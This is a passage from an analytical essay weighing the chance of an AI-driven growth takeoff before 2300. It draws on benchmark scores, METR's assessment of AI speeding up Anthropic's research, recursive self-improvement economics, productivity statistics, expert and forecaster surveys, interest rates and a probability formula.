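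The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. The change can't explain much of the rise. Even if errors had made 42 percent of the original problems impossible, a model that solved 5 percent of the total would have solved only 9 percent of the solvable ones.

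ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5 percent around the test's launch in March 2026 and 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September. The same day, it also reported 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test and helps manage its memory. OpenAI had designed some of that harness's features. The lower score is fairer for comparison with other models, but the difference between the two shows how much performance can depend on the tools around a model.

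AI systems have also gone beyond test problems. In *AI #196*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He says Anthropic has since shortened the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If other mathematicians confirm the result, it will be very hard to argue that AI can only repeat its training data.

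Both tests and the proof involve clearly defined problems with answers that someone can check. Much paid work, such as a manager's, also requires deciding which problem matters, persuading other people, and acting before anyone knows whether the decision was right. Success in mathematics and games is strong evidence that machines can reason, but much weaker evidence about when they could run a hospital.

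### AI doing AI research

AI companies also use their models to build better ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reports that in an internal Anthropic test of making training code run faster, a Claude model achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and a newer one achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited these figures, and Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public.

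Staff surveys are even less reliable. In May 2026, METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and concluded that its survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. In October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive.

Anthropic's threshold for extra safety measures is the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research much faster, but probably not twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before because its tests could no longer measure improvements well.

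METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data, found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index combines many tests into one scale. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's overall estimate as about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

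METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, and attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by about 80 percent, slightly less than Anthropic's threshold. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

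This result calls for caution because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The result also depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

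Even if staff exaggerated, the gap between the survey and the test scores (a 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company) suggests that most of the time AI saves doesn't lead directly to better models.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, self-improvement could still stall. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the condition for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or researchers as

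return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of efficiency on AI > 1

The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of ability. Both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues take the return to be 1.

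They put the last term at 6.5, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the Epoch index by about 0.065 points. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive. From engineers' reports, they estimate the actual gain since coding agents appeared at about 9 percent.

At 9 percent, a one-point improvement leads to a further 0.6 points, then 0.3, then 0.2, and the total never exceeds 2.4 points. AI would therefore speed up its own development without starting an explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

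The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates, which cover somewhat different parts of training. The table shows how the threshold changes if research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18 percent |
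| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13 percent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 percent |

With the highest estimate, the threshold is below 9 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold.

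Even a self-sustaining loop might not last long, because some kinds of improvement have a ceiling. For example, if code already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, research can at most double the code's speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of research than others, which could produce short spurts of progress.

The narrow abilities that help with AI research are distinct from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at most other work. Test scores could then rise very quickly while economic growth stayed near 2 percent, at least for a time. The effect on output depends on whether progress spreads to work that is harder to check.

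### What has reached the economy

American output per hour of work rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. Quarterly figures are erratic, so the change over a year is a better guide. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025 but was only 1.9 percent higher than a year before.

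Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. This only returns growth to about its average for the six decades after the Second World War. The period also began three years before the release of ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused all of the improvement. According to Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival*, Goldman Sachs found in 2025 that the improvement was concentrated in technology and related industries, where AI is most useful, but considered it too early to give AI all the credit.

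Some of AI's effect on output comes from building data centres. Construction adds to output while it is under way, whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for the chips.

Most American firms don't yet use AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share using it had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on the Census Bureau's regular survey. At that pace, it would take about 13 years for every firm to use AI, and the survey counts even firms that use it very little. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three.

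Even where people use AI heavily, much of the gain doesn't reach customers. In software development, where AI is strongest, someone still has to decide what to build, test it, and find people who want it. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied this field. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary of their work, AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

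In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on profits stayed at 37 percent. Profits are an imperfect measure of benefit because competition can lead firms to pass savings on to customers, but the lower prices should then appear as higher output.

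### One formula with two answers

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ by a factor of ten, even when they use the same formula. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two estimates published in 2024, one by Acemoglu and the other by Aghion and Bunel. Both multiply the same kinds of inputs as Korinek and colleagues did for 2030, but they estimate the gain in total factor productivity over ten years.

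| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of those tasks that firms could profitably automate | 23 percent | 50 percent |
| Average cost saving | 27 percent | 40 percent |
| Labour's share of costs in those tasks | 53.5 percent | 57 percent |
| Gain in productivity over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent |

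With Acemoglu's numbers, the calculation is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

which is about 0.07 percent a year. Aghion and Bunel's inputs give 0.68 percent a year. None of their inputs is more than about three times as high as Acemoglu's, but the differences multiply.

Acemoglu's inputs are more outdated. He based the 23 percent figure on a study of computer vision, and the cost saving on experiments with early language models. Systems that can do hours of programming could affect more tasks and save more on each. But evidence from software releases suggests that the savings on one task can be much larger than the savings on a finished product.

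Neither estimate shows much about the next few centuries, because the formula can't produce a takeoff. Even if AI affected every task and firms could profitably automate all of them, with the other inputs at Aghion and Bunel's values, productivity would rise by 0.40 × 0.57, or about 23 percent. That is about ten years of growth at 2 percent. The formula adds up savings on tasks that people already do. It leaves out faster research and AI workers that build more AI workers, which are the main reasons people expect explosive growth.

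### Normal technology or an early stage

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-known explanation for the gap between what AI can do and what it has added to output. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Laboratory progress can be very fast while the later stages take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy roughly as electricity did.

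Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology", explained in a later guide that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant or predictable. In late 2025, they published an article in Asterisk with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes AI research rapidly automating itself. Both groups agreed that existing tests would probably soon become too easy, and that AI might still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, but that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagree mostly about whether and when that will happen, which current productivity figures can't show.

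METR's latest results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. The rapid growth in time horizons also fits their view, since they never claimed that laboratory progress would be slow.

The common reply is that important technologies always show up late in the statistics. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity figures. American productivity growth rose from about 1.5 percent a year to nearly 3 percent in the decade after 1995. Firms had needed time to buy equipment, train staff and redesign their work.

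This is a good reason not to treat small effects in 2026 as evidence that AI will never matter. But it does not support predictions of a takeoff, because the gains from computers faded after about ten years and left the long-run trend unchanged.

The size of AI's effect on growth today is a poor guide to its future effect. Suppose AI added 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2026. If its contribution doubled every year, it would reach 20 points in less than eight years. If it doubled every ten years, it would take more than 75. The figures for 2026 would be the same in both cases, and normal variation in quarterly growth would hide the difference for several years.

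### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a better way to detect an approaching growth explosion. If machines are starting to replace workers throughout the economy, several trends should change well before growth reaches 20 percent. Productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, capital should receive a rising share of income, and the capital stock should grow faster than output, with computers and software making up more of it. Most of his tests were negative, although capital's share of income and the importance of information technology were both rising. Nordhaus concluded that an explosion was not near.

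The latest American figures are still mixed. Labour's share of output in the nonfarm business sector fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Among the tests, this is the strongest sign of an approaching growth explosion. But productivity growth has only returned to its postwar average, and hourly pay rose only 1.0 percent over the year after inflation. In Nordhaus's model, pay should grow ever faster because workers become scarce compared with machines.

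Labour's share also began falling long before AI could do much office work. Economists have blamed globalisation, weaker unions and the growing power of large firms, among other causes. The share was about 63 percent in 2000, so it has fallen by roughly 0.4 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would take about 130 years to reach zero, although a takeoff could begin much earlier if the decline sped up.

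These tests are most useful for the near future. If all of them turned positive, a takeoff within a few decades would become much more likely, regardless of how AI systems score on mathematics problems. If they stay negative, that is good evidence against a takeoff already under way but little evidence about 2100, since the same tests in 1990 would have shown almost no sign of the AI systems of 2026.

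## What surveys, forecasters and investors expect

Test scores suggest that AI is advancing quickly, while productivity figures look almost normal. Surveys show how people who follow the subject weigh this evidence. Most report a median date, the year by which respondents think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. For a forecast to 2300, that date matters less than the probability respondents give to AGI arriving very late or never.

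### A median with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

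Both dates are conditional, because they describe only the futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. Someone who gave AGI a 1 percent chance this century could still answer 2050. Multiplying the two answers gives the overall chance that AGI arrives by 2050:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The table does the same for the experts' other dates.

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
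|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25 percent | 20 percent |
| 2050 | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| 2065 | 75 percent | 60 percent |
| 2100 | 100 percent | 80 percent |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057, seven years later than the headline date. (This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.)

The other 20 percent includes AGI arriving after 2100 or never. It also includes systems that most panellists wouldn't accept as AGI. An AI could transform the economy without meeting the institute's definition, which requires it to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

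The survey has no questions about the years after 2100. In the experts' answers, the chance of no AGI falls from 40 percent by 2065 to 20 percent by 2100. If it kept halving every 35 years, it would be 0.4 percent by 2300. Under Davidson's yearly model, with his best-guess first-trial probability, it would be 14 percent. The experts' answers are consistent with both figures, so they suggest that the chance of no AGI by 2300 is at most about 20 percent, but they set hardly any lower limit.

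### Every task and every job

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. It asks some of them about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

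AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the results. The table compares them with the results of earlier surveys, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| Survey | 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50 percent chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
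|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is hard to justify. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job, and the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption can't explain the difference, because the AI Impacts definitions concern only what machines could do, not whether anyone uses them. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine machines doing "every task" than replacing surgeons and nursery teachers.

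Nobody has a good reason to trust one date and ignore the other. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski combines answers to the two questions and recommends reporting a range instead of a median. The combined answers give a 20 percent chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. That leaves 20 percent for later dates, about the same as the institute's panel gave, although the questions differ enough that the match may be a coincidence.

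The method also makes it hard to express a belief in "never". Some respondents give the years by which the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent. A researcher who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that machines will never reach the milestone has no year to give for 90 percent. Others estimate the chance that this happens by particular years, which avoids the problem. AI Impacts has then usually fitted each person's answers with a curve that always rises to 100 percent eventually, and averaged the curves. The average therefore gives "never" no probability, though some of that probability may appear as very late dates.

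Respondents to the survey also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This is sensible for a question about technology, but it leaves out wars, collapse and perhaps a worldwide ban, any of which could prevent AGI.

Only about 10 percent of the 19,874 people invited in 2024 responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less. Including more of them might well have made the dates earlier. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at those companies. Company staff know more about unreleased systems, but many may have joined because they already expected rapid progress.

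The answers are also unstable, which is a bigger reason for caution. The predicted date for full automation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 66 years earlier by 2024. Respondents clearly had no settled view of the twenty-second century, let alone the twenty-third.

### People who answer "never"

A few polls have offered "never" or "impossible" as an answer. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes one sent to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It asked when superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in almost every field, would be achieved. Of those who replied, 25 percent chose "never" and 67.5 percent chose "in more than 25 years". Superintelligence is a higher standard than AGI, so probably fewer than 25 percent thought AGI impossible.

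Ten years later, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that only 3.9 percent said AGI can't be built, while 22.3 percent said it already exists. Slightly more than half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, which fits a long delay better than the view that AGI has already arrived. The Cybernews definition requires a system to match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, so it is much easier to meet than the institute's.

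Neither poll measures the probability that AGI will never arrive. If every researcher gave "never" a 20 percent chance, nobody would choose it as the most likely outcome. The 3.9 percent is only the share who chose "never", and the average probability could be a good deal higher. A survey of 170 people by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which the 2017 paper also describes, is more helpful. Its median respondent gave a 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2075, which leaves 10 percent for later dates and "never" combined.

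Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, expect much earlier dates. In late July 2026, about 1,900 of them gave a median date of October 2032 for the first general AI system. A question with an easier standard had a median of August 2028. To meet the harder standard, a system must pass a list of tests, including a long conversation with judges and assembling a model car. A system could pass all of them and still be worse than a good accountant or architect at much of their work.

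On a Metaculus date question, forecasters spread their probability over a range of years and can leave some of it beyond the last one. That remainder covers both later arrival and no arrival at all. The median includes it, so unlike the institute's 2050 figure, the median isn't conditional on AGI arriving. But a median of 2032 shows only that forecasters put less than half of their probability on AGI arriving after that year or never. Someone who gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving within five years and a 20 percent chance of being impossible could have the same median as someone certain it would arrive by 2050.

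The scoring also does little to encourage care about the tail. A forecaster who expects AGI soon may find out within a few years whether that was right, but one who thinks it will never arrive has to wait until the question closes. People who think the whole subject is overblown have little reason to take part.

### Forecasters' record so far

Experts have recently underestimated AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests.

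A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the programming set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which were new for AI. This makes the jump less impressive, but the forecast was still wrong, because it expected the result to take five years and it came within weeks.

In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that the best time horizon at an 80 percent success rate would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. During the survey, METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts expected 8 hours by 2030. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would go from 3 hours to 8 in about half a year.

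These errors are good reasons to move the median dates earlier. They are weaker evidence against the 20 percent chance that experts give to dates after 2100, since people can underestimate progress on tests and still be right that some essential ability is missing. AI researchers have also overestimated progress. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

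*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. It also shows that experts disagreed widely on a much clearer question, the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 81 percent, and another quarter gave 30 percent or less. If mathematicians confirm the recently claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, AI will have helped to solve one of these problems 14 years before 2040.

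### Economists and the size of the effect

Unlike surveys about AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked economists and AI experts directly how AI progress would affect growth. In its scenario of very rapid progress, economists' median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5 percent. The median economist's 90th percentile was 7.0 percent, and the median AI expert's was 9.3 percent. Typical respondents therefore gave less than a 10 percent chance to double-digit growth, even in that scenario.

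The forecasts behind these medians varied considerably. When the researchers combined all the economists' distributions, the 90th percentile rose to 8.4 percent, and some experts forecast growth well above 10 percent.

People may answer differently when the question isn't about national accounts. The institute's other panel rated AI on a scale of social importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, its experts gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would be comparable to electricity, and another 35 percent that it would be comparable to agriculture or even to the rise of humans. Electricity left the growth trend unchanged, but in Hanson's reconstruction, growth was hundreds of times faster after farming began than before. If the comparison with farming is taken literally, the economists' forecasts are much too low, although it is easier to make bold predictions on a vague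 scale of importance than about a percentage of output.

The economist Tom Cunningham has collected forecasts of AI's effect on growth and concluded that forecasters disagree much more about how capable AI will become than about how fast firms will adopt it or how easily its services can replace human ones. If he is right, many sceptical economists would change their minds once AI could clearly do most work.

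The Forecasting Research Institute reached the opposite conclusion. It split the variation in its respondents' forecasts into parts and found that they disagreed mainly about the effects of very capable AI. A rough calculation shows why their views about capabilities mattered so little. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 between 6.7 and 20 percent, a difference of 13 percentage points. Rapid progress raised the median growth forecast for 2050 by about one percentage point, so that difference changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points.

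Both findings could be correct. The institute asked about capabilities in 2030, which few respondents expected to be extreme. Even its slow scenario has AI doing half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Cunningham's collection includes forecasts based on very different ideas of what AI will be. But the institute's result matters more for the no-takeoff future. If economists would expect nearly normal growth even from AI that surpasses people at most work, an early date for AGI is not enough to persuade them that a takeoff will follow.

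In an October 2026 Financial Times poll of 94 economists, 54 percent expected AI to raise growth and productivity significantly in many or nearly all of the G20 economies within ten years, according to UDN's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業*. The gain they expect could still be small. The same article cites World Bank figures showing that global productivity growth was 1.4 percent a year in the 2000s and is projected to be 0.8 percent this decade without a major technological change. If AI restored the earlier rate, most people would call the gain significant, but growth would still be well within its historical range.

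None of these economists was forecasting beyond 2050, and those in the Financial Times poll looked only to 2036.

### What interest rates can reveal

Investors have more at stake than people who answer surveys. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that an expected takeoff should already have raised real interest rates, the rates that remain after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. The standard equation is

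r = ρ + θ × g

where r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption per person, and ρ measures impatience, including the fear of not being alive to spend the money. The last term, θ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.

If θ is 1 and investors are certain that growth will rise from 2 to 30 percent, the interest rate is 28 percentage points higher for as long as the faster growth lasts. Real yields on long-term government bonds have stayed in the low single digits. Chow and his co-authors conclude that markets don't expect a takeoff, or extinction, within about 30 years.

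This is convincing evidence that investors aren't confident of a takeoff, but it can't rule out a modest probability. Suppose growth is 2 percent a year for the next 20 years, then either stays there or jumps to 30 percent for ten years. The table uses the same theory, with θ at 1, to show how much the chance of a jump should add to the yield on a 30-year bond.

| Chance of the jump | Added yield |
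|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.3 percentage points |
| 20 percent | 0.7 percentage points |
| 50 percent | 2.0 percentage points |
| 100 percent | 8.1 percentage points |

A small chance of a takeoff has only a weak effect on yields because a bond is mainly valuable in futures where its owner isn't rich. After a takeoff, its fixed payment would matter little to someone whose income had risen more than tenfold. Investors who consider a takeoff unlikely but possible therefore still price the bond mostly for ordinary growth. A 0.7-point difference in yields is hard to separate from the effects of other influences such as inflation, government borrowing and central bank policy.

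*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, avoids part of this problem by looking at how yields changed around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made a takeoff seem more likely, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the theory, the fall means investors lowered their growth forecasts or became less worried about extreme outcomes.

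The sample contains few releases, though, and a strong model can still disappoint investors who had hoped for a stronger one. AI could also lower interest rates if workers who fear losing their jobs save more, even while expecting the economy as a whole to boom. The simplest theory leaves out this effect. The results are evidence that investors did not widely expect an imminent takeoff, at least in 2023 and 2024, but investors could be wrong about AI, just as experts have been.

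Bond prices also can't show much about what investors expect in the distant future. The longest inflation-linked bonds that the American government sells last 30 years, and Britain's last around 50. An investor who was certain of a takeoff in 2090 would have little reason to pay a different price for any of them than an investor who expected no takeoff.

### Next year's growth and a bet on 2033

Banks' annual forecasts cover a much shorter period. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026) puts forecasts of American growth in 2027 at 1.9 to 2.5 percent, down from an expected 2.6 percent in 2026. Growth is expected to slow mainly because AI investment may rise more slowly, so these forecasts treat AI mostly as construction and equipment spending. Goldman Sachs' chief US economist doesn't expect AI to displace workers faster until at least 2028.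 The forecasts are good evidence against a takeoff starting in 2027, which few people predict, but they contain almost no information about 2040.

Benjamin Moll's bet extends a little further, to the end of 2033. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), his side loses if American output per person rises in one year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak by then. Because the rise is measured from the peak, a rebound after a deep recession wouldn't count. William MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel are betting on such a rise, and Robin Hanson is on Moll's side.

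Moll would pay $80,000 if he lost and receive $20,000 if he won. He breaks even when the chance of losing, p, satisfies

p × $80,000 = (1 − p) × $20,000

which makes p 20 percent. The bet is therefore attractive to Moll if he thinks the chance of such a jump is below 20 percent, and to his opponents if they think it is above. It doesn't reveal how far below or above. Given his doubts about double-digit growth, Moll presumably has a much lower figure in mind.

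A single year of 15 percent growth would win the bet for MacAskill and Patel even if growth then returned to 2 percent. If Moll wins, AI will not have produced such a jump within seven years, but it could still do so in the remaining 267 years before 2300.

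## Combining the evidence into a probability

Estimating the probability of a no-takeoff future requires combining several kinds of evidence, most of which bear on only part of the question. It also requires a starting probability, and people disagree about whether a takeoff or steady growth needs the stronger evidence.

### The burden of proof

A common first reaction is that a takeoff within a few generations would be so extraordinary that only overwhelming evidence should convince anyone. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill gives a careful version of this argument, about influence rather than growth. He examines the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, a person picked at random has about a 1 in 100 million chance of being among the million most influential.

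Raising that chance to 10 percent would require evidence about 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just passes the usual test of significance gives a factor of around 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as decisive. He doubts that informal arguments about AI could have a Bayes factor in the millions.

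He also calls the claim "fishy", because people could easily come to believe it by mistake. If one such claim in 1,000 were true, and people accepted every true one and 1 percent of the false ones, about 91 percent of the claims they accepted would be false.

This argument is much weaker against a takeoff before 2300. If growth jumped in 2150, people alive today wouldn't have to be especially influential, and MacAskill thinks the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous and criticises both of his main arguments.

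Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* starts from a similar calculation. People have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on the definition of "human". If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky also considers it reasonable to think that people will spread through the galaxy within the next 100,000 years. In that case, each of the next 1,000 centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. He estimates a 15 to 30 percent chance for this century. He accepts that a gap this large still needs evidence, though far less than a gap of a factor of 10 million would.

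His other reply is that every alternative is extraordinary too. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky argues that even someone who expects expansion through the galaxy to take 500 years, or 100,000, still believes that we live at the very start of a change that could shape billions of years. He thinks it more likely than not that the expansion never happens, but being sure of that would require great confidence about the limits of technology, the choices of future people, or human extinction. Steady growth is also extraordinary, because 2 percent a year is extremely fast by historical standards and can last at most about 8,200 more years.

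This is a good answer to anyone who treats steady growth as the safe, normal assumption, but it doesn't help much in estimating when that growth will end. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky says such a distant limit matters today because taking a very long view helps him see how strange and brief the present is, and makes people more open to unusual futures. That is reasonable, but if steady growth were equally likely to end at any time in the next 8,200 years, the chance of its ending before 2300 would be only about 3 percent.

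The burden of proof depends mostly on what one compares a takeoff with. The last row of the table uses an assumed one-third chance that AGI would cause explosive growth.

| Comparison | Chance of a takeoff before 2300 | Bayes factor needed to reach 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive century in 1,000 | 0.3 percent | About 360 |
| Two steps up in growth in 12,000 years | 5 percent | About 20 |
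| Base rate for ambitious technologies | 14 percent | About 6 |

The base rate for technologies seems the best of these, because it takes into account that people are now trying to build AGI, whereas in most centuries nobody was. The claim that growth will stay steady until 2300 also needs evidence, since steady growth would have to continue for almost twice as long as it has already lasted.

### Three inputs

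The probability of the no-takeoff future can be written as

P = (1 − A × E) × S

where A is the chance that people build AGI by 2300, E is the chance that AGI then causes explosive growth before 2300, and S is the chance that growth stays between 1 and 3 percent if no explosion occurs. The remaining probability, 1 − S, covers stagnation, collapse, and growth that is fast but not explosive, such as 6 percent a year for a generation.

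The inputs below are illustrations of how the formula works, not estimates.

| Illustrative view | A | E | S | Chance of an explosion | No-takeoff future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical of AI | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 6 percent | 56 percent |
| Intermediate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 24 percent | 38 percent |
| Expects a takeoff | 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 78 percent | 9 percent |

For the intermediate view, the calculation is

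(1 − 0.6 × 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.38

A and E have to refer to the same kind of AGI. Sempere, a forecaster, suggests in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023) that AI could meet a definition of AGI precise enough to forecast and still not change the world very much. A more demanding definition lowers A but raises E. Taking A from a forecast about passing a list of tests, and E from a model in which machines replace every worker, will make the chance of an explosion much too high.

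### Steady growth with and without AGI

A single value of S hides an important difference. Without AGI, growth will probably fade for lack of researchers. AGI that caused no explosion could make up the shortage, or it could push growth well above 3 percent. Separating the two cases gives

P = (1 − A) × S0 + A × (1 − E) × S1

where S0 is the chance that growth stays in the band without AGI, and S1 is the chance if AGI arrives but no explosion follows.

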